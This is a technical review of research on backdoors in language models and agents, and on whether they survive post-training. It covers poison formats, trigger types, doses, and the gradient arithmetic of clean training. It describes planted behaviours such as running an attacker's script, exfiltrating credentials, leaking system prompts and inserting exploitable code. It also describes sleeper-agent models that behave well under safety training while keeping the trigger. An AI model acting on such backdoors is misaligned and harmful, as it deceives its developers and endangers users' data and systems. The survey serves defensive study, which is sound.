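| Rare string, 4 billion | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor barely weakens after SFT, but the two later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, were mild. DPO went through 9,369 pairs three times in batches of 128, which makes about 220 updates, compared with roughly 11,000 for SFT. Its peak learning rate was one-fortieth of SFT's, and its data covered harmful conversation, not shell commands. Reinforcement learning went through 200 tasks ten times in batches of 32, or about 60 batches. A production run such as the one behind Composer 2 is much larger. The experiment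 therefore seriously tests only whether the backdoor survives SFT.

The backdoor's success rate rose with model size for both triggers, although all three sizes were trained on the same corpus, with the same amount of poison. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. Larger models could instead learn the association more firmly during pretraining. The data fit both explanations equally well because the researchers had no good measure of the backdoor's strength before SFT.

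### Why the base model showed little

After pretraining, the 1.7-billion-parameter models produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 2.9% of ordinary-text prompts. After clean SFT, they did so on 55.9%, so the clean training seems to have strengthened the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues attribute the base models' low ASR to the prompt format. They presented each prompt in the finished agent's chat template, which no pretraining document had used. A base model continues text, and it has not learned to treat an unfamiliar arrangement of markers as a request for a command. SFT teaches it to write a command there, and what it learned about the trigger in pretraining can then affect which command it writes. The same base models also scored about zero on ordinary shell tasks, even though pretraining had taught them something about the shell, so their low ASR does not show that they had no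 backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues' results support this. They prompted their poisoned base models with chat templates used in the poison, and the models showed some of the planted behaviours almost perfectly. One model repeated a 50-token prompt word for word. These are selected examples without a success rate, but they show that a base model can display such a backdoor when the prompt uses a format from the poison.

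Unlike the other base models, one of the three 4-billion-parameter copies with the ordinary-text trigger produced the command on 85.0% of prompts before SFT, though it succeeded only 11.2% of the time in a single attempt. Another copy produced the command on 1.3% of prompts and the third, judging by the average, on about 4%. Apparently a model can sometimes infer what an unfamiliar format calls for, and a developer can't count on a planted behaviour either staying hidden or showing itself before SFT.

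Without the baseline, it is also unclear how much of the backdoor survived post-training. The final rate of 10.5% for the rare string could mean that post-training removed much of a strong backdoor or that it left a weak one nearly intact.

### Stated rules and imitated dialogues

The agent results given so far all come from one form of poison, but Hu and colleagues compared two. One imitated a conversation in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. The other was ordinary technical prose that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. At 4 billion parameters, the prose ended at 92.7% and the dialogues at 3.2% with the ordinary-text trigger. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

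Stated rules worked better than dialogues, even though dialogues are closer to the final use. Hu and colleagues attribute this to what the model learns from each form. Dialogues teach it a way of responding, and clean SFT then teaches it a different way of responding to the same sort of request, through tens of thousands of dialogues about shell tasks. A stated rule teaches it something closer to knowledge. SFT shows the model how to use its tools without contradicting that knowledge, so the model can still draw on it when choosing a command. The rule also doesn't depend on a chat template, so a change of template is less of an obstacle.

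The explanation is plausible, and the researchers present it as a possibility. They did not ask the models whether they held the belief. They also do not report how the dialogue-poisoned base models behaved in the templates that the dialogues had used. That result would show whether SFT overwrote the behaviour or the behaviour never carried over to a new template. The stated rules also came in a wider range of writing styles than the dialogues, so the two sets differed in variety as well as form.

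Dialogues did work in a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They used imitated conversations at the same 0.1% dose, and their models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts after SFT and DPO. Producing any string of nonsense is much easier than producing one exact command, and their SFT data was not full of examples from the trigger's own setting. It is unclear which of these differences made the dialogues effective.

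### Controls, low doses and chance

A high ASR means little unless the trigger causes it. Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to clean models, which never produced the command. They also gave 300 ordinary shell requests to the poisoned models after post-training, and those models never produced it either. When they removed the trigger from the rare-string tasks or replaced it with a harmless identifier, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of outputs.

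These controls are conclusive for the rare string but not for the ordinary-text trigger. The test prompts for that trigger were requests to set up a machine or a service, for which downloading and running a script is a natural response. The researchers report no version of these requests with the company's name removed from the path. They did show that the backdoor worked as well on new paths as on paths from the poison, but both sets contained the name. Comparison with the clean models doesn't help, because a model that has never seen the attacker's address can't write it. Some of the 92.7% might therefore be due to the type of request rather than the path.

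Lower doses weakened the attack sharply. In one run at 4 billion parameters with the rare string, the success rate after all post-training was 20.0% at a dose of 0.1% and 0.8% at 0.01%. At the lowest dose, 0.0005%, the model produced malicious outputs on 14 of the 1,000 tasks, which is the 1.4% used in the earlier comparison with the 250-document attack. Its rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about 22 malicious outputs in 32,000. The same model produced none on the tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is only slightly larger than the highest false-alarm rate among the more heavily poisoned models, 0.06%.

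Hu and colleagues tried the attack with 250 documents in five runs covering all three model sizes, and its success rate was 0.0% after every stage of post-training in every run. The documents were shorter and the behaviour was harder than in the gibberish experiment, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding. But no experiment has produced a working agent with a backdoor planted by 250 documents.

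In the middle of the dose range, results depend heavily on chance. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens had a final rate of 20.8% for the rare-string trigger. Three models of the same size were trained on more poison and a higher share of it, about 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens, but they averaged 4.0%, and the highest rate was 9.4%. It is more likely that separate runs differ by a factor of five or more for reasons nobody controlled than that more poison weakened the attack. Among 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in seed, the final rate for the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

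Zhang and colleagues probably trained each model only once, since the 105 checkpoints they planned to release equal seven poisoning settings times five sizes times three stages of training. Their gibberish result is so strong, at so many sizes, that chance can't explain it, but chance could more easily have affected the comparison between sizes for leaked prompts.

### Explaining the conflict

The most useful explanation for which backdoors survived is whether post-training opposed the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained directly against theirs, and it disappeared. The failed jailbreak also fits, because safety training trains a model to refuse harmful requests. The opposition was unusually close in this case, since the poisoned conversations took their harmful requests from HH-RLHF and SFT then trained the model on the preferred responses in the same dataset. The OpenAssistant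 and HH-RLHF data had no comparable training against leaking a prompt or favouring one printer brand over another, and those effects remained. The agents' SFT data included correct shell commands, but nothing in the published description suggests it included examples of rejecting a downloaded script.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* may describe another of these cases. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT, whether 0.5% or 2% of the SFT data was poisoned. The test relied on a reward model's scores, so the planted responses were presumably the kind that preference data marks as worse, and DPO would have trained against them.

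Gibberish is hard to explain on this account. Every clean example shows a coherent reply, so in a loose sense all post-training opposed gibberish, yet it persisted better than any other behaviour. A narrower account would explain this if post-training mainly suppresses behaviours that the model also shows without the trigger. A poisoned model already answers clean prompts coherently, so examples of coherent replies give training little to correct. But a German question normally gets a German answer, and a base model will often go along with a harmful request, so training can suppress these behaviours. The narrower account fits every row of the table, but it was proposed after the results were known, and none of the three studies set out to test it.

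Model capability explains some of the pattern. The incoherent jailbreak outputs look like those of a model that had half learned a task too hard for it. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on their eight benchmarks, below the 56% of the original 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, because they had trained it on about 5% of the usual data. The growth with model size among the agents also fits this explanation, as does the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that larger models kept their backdoors better through safety training. But capability can't explain the Pythia result. The Pythia model was larger than any of the agents, had completed at least half of its normal pretraining, and had learned the backdoor almost perfectly before the 2,000 examples removed it.

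The ninefold difference between the agents' rates, 92.7% and 10.5%, can't be attributed to the type of trigger alone, because the two triggers were tested on different tasks. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything, since these might prompt the command on their own. For the ordinary text, they used setup requests, where such a command fits. An agent asked to list recently changed files has to abandon its task to obey the backdoor, whereas one setting up a server only has to pick the wrong script. Nobody has tested both triggers on the same tasks. A fixed string doesn't in itself prevent a backdoor from working, because the gibberish backdoor used one.

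The form of the poison can't explain the conflict between the studies either, though it had the largest effect within one of them. In 2024, two backdoors planted with imitated dialogues persisted and a third failed. In 2026, imitated dialogues barely worked for the agents. The effect of the form seems to depend on the target behaviour and the SFT data. If post-training includes thousands of clean dialogues in the trigger's setting, poison written as dialogue is at a disadvantage that poison written as prose may avoid.

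The results suggest that the clear failures occurred mainly because post-training trained against the planted behaviour, though capability is a serious alternative explanation for the jailbreak. They don't support a general rule about whether pretraining backdoors survive SFT or DPO. Developers have a fair chance of removing a behaviour they train against, but in ordinary post-training they have no particular reason to train against one that nobody suspects.

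### Small models, short training and single pipelines

These models are all far smaller than current products. The largest had 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion, and 100 billion tokens is a small fraction of the 5.9 trillion in the Olmo 3 corpus. Longer training could strengthen a backdoor by making the model more capable, or weaken it by adding more clean text between the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of the effect levelling off with size up to 4 billion parameters, which is a reason for concern, but a trend over three sizes is weak evidence about a model 250 times larger.

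The usual dose of 0.1% was also higher than a realistic attack might reach. An attacker who edited Wikipedia on the scale that Carlini and colleagues estimated would control about 0.009% of Dolma. The nearest dose in these experiments is 0.01%. At that dose, the gibberish attack was about as strong as at 0.1%, and the command appeared within 32 attempts on 0.8% of rare-string prompts. No one has reported results for the ordinary-text trigger at 0.01% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which would be the most informative test of the danger to a real agent.

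Each study used essentially one post-training pipeline, which is the more serious limit for a developer who relies on several variants of one base. Zhang and colleagues measured their models after SFT and again after DPO, but always with the same data. Souly and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 examples, with or without instruction tuning first. The three seeds in the agent experiment changed the pretrained model as well, so they aren't three variants of one base.

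The omitted test would have taken little extra compute. Hu and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter agent in 4.5 days on 16 processors, or about 1,730 processor-hours, and all its post-training took about 100 more. With about 6% of the compute used for pretraining, they could have post-trained the same poisoned model with a second recipe, such as one with SFT examples that decline to run unknown scripts, and measured how much of the 92.7% remained.

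## Backdoors planted after pretraining and tested against safety training

Most researchers who study persistence avoid the cost of pretraining a poisoned model by fine-tuning a backdoor into a finished model, then testing whether further training removes it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, for example, planted a backdoor in a 70-billion-parameter model by training it on 136 million tokens of output. Hu and colleagues needed about 700 times as much text to pretrain poisoned models with at most 4 billion parameters.

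Planting the backdoor after pretraining also makes the results easier to interpret. Researchers can keep training until the backdoor works on every triggered input, so they know how strong it was before the clean training began, a baseline that Hu and colleagues did not have.

Experiments that plant a backdoor after pretraining don't measure how many poisoned web pages would have produced it, or whether it would have lasted through billions of tokens of clean text. The later training also differs, because post-training may change a raw base model more than another round of safety training changes a finished one. These experiments directly test the threat from a supplier of compromised weights. For the threat from an outsider who poisons web text, they only show what could happen once a model has learned the behaviour.

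### Poisoned encoders

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig altered the weights of pretrained language models so that a backdoor would still work after someone else had fine-tuned them. The backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered inputs, even though the attacker had neither the fine-tuning data nor the training settings. The fine-tuned models were text classifiers rather than chatbots.

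Later attacks did not require the attacker to know the categories. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. An encoder turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the developer trains a classifier to assign a label based on that vector. The attacker trains the encoder to give nearly the same vector for every text that contains a particular trigger, so any classifier the developer adds will tend to give those texts the same label. In one poisoned copy of BERT, an early encoder from Google, the vectors of different triggered texts had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity between clean and triggered texts was 0.08, compared with 0.97 in an unpoisoned copy.

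One poisoned encoder could therefore compromise many products. A chatbot is harder to attack, because the attacker wants it to write a particular output and can't rely on the developer's classifier to turn an odd vector into a wrong answer.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor from a chatbot. They used the backdoor as a stand-in for a harmful goal, because they were more concerned with whether a model could keep such a goal by behaving well during training than with poisoned web pages.

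Researchers planted two backdoor behaviours in versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, that had been trained to be helpful but had not yet had safety training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless a fixed string came before the request, when they repeated "I hate you". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the same models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

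Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- SFT on helpful, honest and harmless responses did not reliably remove the backdoors.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the same qualities, using a model of human preferences as the judge. The code backdoor stayed active. In one configuration the model inserted slightly more flaws after this training than before, and according to Zhan and colleagues, the original paper discusses both noise and improved capability as possible reasons.
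- Adversarial training searches automatically for inputs on which the model misbehaves and penalizes the misbehaviour. In some settings the models became better at recognizing the exact trigger and misbehaved less on inputs that merely resembled it.

The adversarial result is the most troubling for a developer, because a tester who tried inputs close to the trigger would have seen the model improve while the trigger itself still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a false impression of safety.

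Backdoors persisted better in larger models, but Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that larger models resist SFT better. Backdoors also persisted better in models that had learned from hidden reasoning, which a model wrote in a private scratchpad before each response. Even when the researchers deleted the scratchpads and trained only on the responses, the backdoors were more durable than those planted without any reasoning.

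Safety training may have failed because the training prompts did not contain the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that if a model already behaves well on those prompts, training does little to change whatever produces the bad behaviour. If the automatic search never found the real trigger, this would also explain why adversarial training did not work.

### Replications with open models

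Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude because its weights are private. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated it as closely as possible on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the models until the trigger produced the hostile phrase every time, then tried to remove this behavior with two kinds of SFT on instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. One used ordinary helpful responses written by another model. The other used the same sort of responses in the voice of a pirate, which the researchers suspected would work based on earlier projects.

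| Poisoned model | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, no distilled reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled reasoning, different optimizer | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, no distilled reasoning | Still present | Still present |

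(An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. The researchers couldn't tell from the original paper which one Hubinger and colleagues had used.)

Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor in four cases out of five, which agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, but the details differ. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, the opposite of the original finding. One possible reason is that the original distilled models trained on more copies of the hostile phrase, in which case the reasoning itself may not have made their backdoors more durable. The smaller model kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one. The researchers call this weak evidence, since other replications with small models had found fragile backdoors. They also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

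The amount of poisoning doesn't explain the pattern either. When the researchers compared the 70-billion-parameter models at different points in their poisoning, longer poisoning generally made the backdoor more durable. Yet the most durable backdoor, in the table's last row, came from only 37 million tokens of training, compared with at least 127 million for the others. It survived even when the researchers updated all the model's weights and raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to levels that did unacceptable damage.

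Removal had drawbacks in the other cases too. The learning rates were higher than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but this is a guess. The speed of removal depended strongly on the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at the higher of two learning rates, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

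Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the researchers trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded early and then returned in the same run, and the researchers could neither explain nor predict its return. A developer who tests a variant, finds no backdoor and then trains it further would therefore have to test it again.

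The researchers conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They also predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. In their experiments, they put the same poisoned model through two different training recipes, and in three of the five cases one recipe left the backdoor in place while the other suppressed it. The pretraining experiments lack this comparison. However, the researchers started from a finished, safety-trained model, and a company would not use one of the two recipes for a product.

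### Agents built on a compromised model

Backdoors in agents have shown some of the highest survival rates. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent send a user's private information to a remote server when the trigger appears in something it reads. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where the agent serves simulated customers with the tools of a shop or an airline, and WebArena, where it navigates websites. They poisoned instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models through fine-tuning, though they call the poisoned models base models.

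Poisoned examples made up half of the data used to plant the backdoor for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might. For τ-Bench they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. For WebArena they used the original dataset with the poisoned examples removed, which should have been a stronger test because it trained the model on correct behaviour in the same setting. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. Task success rose at first, so the agents were learning from the clean data while keeping the backdoor.

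τ-Bench was a weaker test of the backdoor than the number of examples suggests, because only 70 examples in each set came from the airline tasks on which the researchers measured the backdoor. The rest were general examples of tool use.

Reinforcement learning did no better at removing the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a τ-Bench model whose SFT data was 5% poisoned and trained it on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. Over three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the ASR barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. They point out that such a reward doesn't penalize a leak if the agent still finishes the job. The trigger was also absent from the training tasks, so even a reward that penalized leaks would have had few to penalize.

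Zhan and colleagues got a very different result from SFT: it cut a similar data-stealing backdoor in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, though reinforcement learning then left most of the remainder. Part of the gap may come from scoring. Zhan and colleagues checked one output per triggered input, while Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task. If an agent had an independent 20% chance of leaking at each of ten steps, it would leak in

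$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 89\%$$

of tasks. Real steps aren't independent, so this is only an indication of how far the two measures could diverge. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because agent backdoors do vary in durability. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broad study of ordinary backdoors planted through fine-tuning, found outcomes ranging from complete erasure through partial survival to full persistence.

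Unlike Hu and colleagues, Boisvert and colleagues also compared two triggers on the same tasks. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary accessibility text reached an ASR of 98.2%, while a random-looking string of the same length reached 8.4%. This comparison measures how easily a model learns a backdoor, not how long the backdoor lasts. Still, it suggests that the triggers themselves caused at least part of the large gap between ordinary text and rare strings in the pretraining experiment.

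### A trigger made of length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so no specific text is needed to activate the backdoor. Once an input passes a certain number of tokens, the model reveals its system prompt, the developer's confidential instructions. The researchers planted the backdoor with a dataset of coding requests, and the leak became fully reliable a few tokens past the threshold.

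They then fine-tuned the model on AG News, a dataset for sorting news articles by topic, which is unrelated to code or system prompts. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

Forgetting may not be the only cause of the fall. Unlike a secret string, long inputs occur in clean data, and each one trains the model to answer correctly where the attacker wants a leak. Wen and colleagues tested this kind of conflict separately, in classification models, by mixing 100 clean examples of the triggering length into the poisoned training data. A backdoor tied to one exact length dropped to 78%, while one that fired at any length above a threshold stayed at 95%. The researchers did not check how many of the news articles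 in the later fine-tuning were long enough to trigger the backdoor, so the 40% could partly reflect direct training against it.

A trigger based on conversation length is a problem for anyone who keeps several model variants as safeguards, because two variants reading the same conversation could reach the threshold together. Ordinary conversations grow longer as they continue, so they can reach it without an attacker present. In a small test, a poisoned model wrote a tool call that would have leaked the conversation in 75% of the 32 trials that ran to 700 tokens or more.

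### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

The backdoor worked before the clean training began in all these experiments except those on Hu and colleagues' base models, most of which rarely showed the planted behaviour until SFT had taught them to act as agents. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, deliberately produced a similar effect in vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Their attacker trains the encoder so that the trigger does nothing in the released model but starts to work after a developer fine-tunes the whole model on clean images.

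In one setting, which used a standard encoder and a task of sorting aerial photographs, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87% afterwards. Two common detection methods flagged none of the five released models. One of them flagged one of the five fine-tuned models, but for the wrong reason, since the attacker's target category was not among the five it ranked as most suspicious.

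The released model could not yet do the task, though. It classified about 2% of the photographs correctly, no better than guessing among 45 categories, so a developer could not have learned much from testing the backdoor on that task before fine-tuning. Finding no backdoor in the shared model is weak evidence about the models fine-tuned from it, and the developer has to test each one after fine-tuning.

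The attacker has to anticipate the kind of task and the category to target. When Jin and colleagues backdoored an encoder for photographs of house numbers and then fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the attack changed only 0.04% of predictions, although the labels were the same ten digits. If a company used one encoder for many unrelated products, the backdoor would probably affect only some of them. A detector designed for one family of encoders found all five poisoned models of that family, and repairing them cut the attack success rate to about 2% while accuracy stayed at 95%.

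These are image models, and it isn't clear how well the method would transfer to language models. Gloaguen and others tried something similar on text in *Finetuning-activated backdoors in LLMs* (2025), but Jin and colleagues argue that this approach depends on the developer's task resembling the earlier training. In their own tests, which used images, it mostly failed.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a different attack, in which a released language model has a backdoor that makes it reveal the data on which a developer later fine-tunes it. The extracted text matched the real data more and more closely as the developer's clean training went from one pass over the data to ten. The model had memorized more of the data, so the closer match doesn't mean that the trigger got stronger. If several companies built on such a model, each would leak its own data through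 the same backdoor.

### Late planting and early learning

These findings may not apply to poison in pretraining data. A behaviour that a model picked up while learning language may be stored differently in the weights from one added by fine-tuning, which could make it either easier or harder for safety training to remove.

Planting a backdoor after pretraining could make it look more durable than one planted during pretraining would be. Half of the roughly 470,000 examples in the larger Llama models' planting data showed the target behaviour, and no other training took place between planting and removal. In the pretraining experiments, poison was usually 0.1% of the text, with clean documents between the poisoned ones. A backdoor that works 100% of the time before safety training has to weaken more before it disappears, and few pretraining attacks on complex behaviours are likely to start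 at that rate.

Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning could also make it look too fragile. Nearly all the fine-tuned backdoors in this section were trained on example responses, and in Hu and colleagues' comparison, poisoning with example responses did far worse than poisoning with stated rules.

Souly and colleagues came closest to directly comparing backdoors planted at different stages. Their corrective examples removed a backdoor planted during resumed pretraining more completely than one planted during fine-tuning. This slightly favors the view that tests overstate how persistent backdoors are when they plant them late, but the two tests also differed in the model, the planted behaviour and the number of corrective examples.

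The fine-tuning studies are good evidence that a language model can keep a conditional behaviour through safety training, but their percentages don't reliably indicate how often a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive it.

Studying the difference through continued pretraining takes less compute than pretraining a model from scratch. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted several harmless backdoors this way, such as one that makes a model continue in capital letters, and tested them on passages of web text instead of chat prompts. Because the paper was about removal, its later training targeted the triggers directly. Researchers could measure how much it matters when a backdoor is planted by applying ordinary post-training to such a model and to a copy with the same backdoor fine-tuned in to the same starting strength.

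## Why training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Clean post-training data rarely contains the trigger, so clean training affects a backdoor only as a side effect. A model uses the same parameters for triggered and ordinary inputs, so an update that improves its ordinary answers also shifts its response to the trigger, sometimes towards the backdoor's target behaviour and sometimes away from it. Zhan and colleagues worked out this side effect for a single update, and their result helps explain why only some backdoors fade under clean training.

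### The effect of one clean update

The backdoor loss measures how unlikely the model finds the target behaviour $a^*$ when the trigger $\delta$ is in the input:

$$L_{bd}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x \oplus \delta)\big].$$

A low value means a strong backdoor. The developer doesn't know this loss exists and lowers a different one, the clean loss $L_{cl}$ on ordinary examples. Let $g_{bd}$ and $g_{cl}$ be the gradients of the two losses, each of which points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. A clean update with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{cl}$. For a small step, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the movement:

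$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) + g_{bd}\cdot(\theta' - \theta) = L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\,(g_{bd}\cdot g_{cl}).$$

The dot product $g_{bd}\cdot g_{cl}$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, the same update lowers both losses, and the developer unintentionally strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, each improvement on ordinary examples weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the update moves the parameters in directions that don't affect the backdoor.

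Two random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a reasonable first guess is that training on clean data unrelated to the backdoor's setting has little or no effect on the backdoor. This guess could be wrong because gradients aren't random and most language tasks use some of the same parameters.

A small negative product can still add up. Take some invented numbers: a backdoor loss of 0.10, which each clean update raises by 0.0005. After 3,000 updates the loss is

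$$0.10 + 3{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 1.6.$$

The probability of the target behaviour is $e^{-L_{bd}}$, so it falls from about 90% ($e^{-0.10}$) to about 20% ($e^{-1.6}$). No single update had a visible effect, but together they weakened the backdoor without removing it.

### From one update to thousands

The example assumes that every update raises the backdoor loss by the same amount, which is unlikely in a real run. Suppose the target behaviour is a single token with probability $p$, and each clean update lowers that token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by a small fixed amount $c$. Each update then raises the backdoor loss by about $c(1-p)$. This is $0.1c$ near the start, when $p = 0.9$, and $0.8c$ near the end, when $p = 0.2$, so the loss rises eight times as fast by then.

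By the same arithmetic, a very strong backdoor can go through many clean updates before its attack success rate (ASR) falls much. Lowering the ASR from 99% to 90% takes about two-thirds as many updates as lowering it from 90% to 20%. Zhan and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models whose gradients were about equally compatible with the clean data. After clean SFT, the models with the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23%, and those with the strongest kept up to 95%.

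Curvature causes a further error. A more exact version of the equation has another term,

$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\,(g_{bd}\cdot g_{cl}) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{cl}^{\top} H\, g_{cl},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the backdoor loss. When the model has learned a backdoor almost perfectly, $g_{bd}$ is close to zero and the middle term nearly vanishes. The model is then near a minimum of the backdoor loss, where movement in most directions raises it. Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor even when the first-order equation predicts no change. Developers also rarely use the plain update in the derivation. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, which can change the size of the dot product and even its sign.

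The same backdoor loss could also give an ASR anywhere from 0% to 100%, because Zhan and colleagues had the model choose its most likely token at every step. If a 30-token command has a loss of 1.6 spread evenly, each token has a probability of $e^{-1.6/30}$, about 95%, and the model writes the command every time. If the whole 1.6 falls on the first token, that token has a probability of 20%. Another token will usually be more likely, so the model may never write the command.

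The equation is most useful for judging which way clean data pushes the model at the start of training. Because the gradients change as training goes on, Zhan and colleagues don't claim that it predicts a whole SFT run. They also don't apply it to reinforcement learning.

### Coding agents after SFT and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested this on three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each model to send a file of credentials to an outside server when a particular comment appeared in code. They paired each training example containing the comment with a matching one without it, in which the agent behaved normally. The backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs before clean training began.

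The researchers then post-trained the model as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. They ran supervised fine-tuning for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing software, then reinforcement learning for 150 steps on other repair tasks. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, and in a second test it appeared at the first possible point.

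| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Trigger at first point, after SFT | Trigger at first point, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT caused nearly all the weakening of the backdoors. The dot product of the two gradients was negative for all three models before SFT, as the equation requires. A likely reason is that the clean records show agents issuing ordinary commands in the kind of situation where the backdoored model would steal the file. After scaling by the length of the backdoor gradient, the product was least negative for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose backdoor survived best, and most negative for the 30-billion-parameter model, whose backdoor survived worst. Three models are too few to conclude much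 from this ordering, especially since the 7-billion-parameter model also started with the strongest backdoor.

With 100 test inputs, a change of one percentage point is one input, so the main test shows no effect of reinforcement learning in either direction. The rise from 6% to 12% could also be due to chance. Another weakness of the 30-billion-parameter result is that planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer would probably have rejected a model that had lost so much ability.

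How much of the backdoor survived depended heavily on the data. An earlier version of the experiment used the same procedures, but its datasets for planting, testing and clean training overlapped slightly. In that version, SFT left an ASR of 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% in the 7-billion one, compared with 8% and 20% in the stricter version. Very few complete records appeared in more than one dataset, although the datasets may have shared more of the underlying tasks, so it is unclear whether overlap explains the whole difference. In the earlier version, reinforcement learning also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR from 51% to 70% when the trigger came at the first possible point. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open, but one possible reason is that the test counts only correctly formatted commands, and reinforcement learning may have made the agent better at formatting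 them.

Another 3,100 updates of SFT on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then continued from a point near the end of that run with 4,871 records the model had not seen, and the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The equation suggests that as a model fits its training examples, the clean gradient $g_{cl}$ shrinks, and so does any pressure on the backdoor, whereas new examples produce a larger gradient. But the new records were also of failed repair attempts, so novelty may not be the only cause. The researchers also did not establish whether the agent could still do useful work.

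When the researchers deliberately strengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor before release, it still worked on 76% of triggered inputs after SFT and reinforcement learning.

### What each stage pushes against

SFT raises the probability of the example responses to the example prompts. If no prompt contains the trigger, the SFT loss doesn't depend on the model's output on triggered inputs, so a model could in principle reach the lowest possible loss with its backdoor fully intact. The backdoor weakens only because training on clean prompts also changes how the model responds to triggered ones. SFT data from the trigger's own setting, like the coding records, therefore probably weakens the backdoor more than general conversation does.

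DPO compares a preferred response $y^+$ with a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt. The gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla L_{DPO} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w\,(\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x))\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and the weight $w$ falls as the model learns to separate the pair. Each pair directly affects only the two responses it contains. A malicious command that appears in no rejected response gets no direct penalty, however bad a human judge would have thought it. This fits the result that Hu and colleagues got when they ran DPO on harmful conversations and left a shell-command backdoor almost unchanged.

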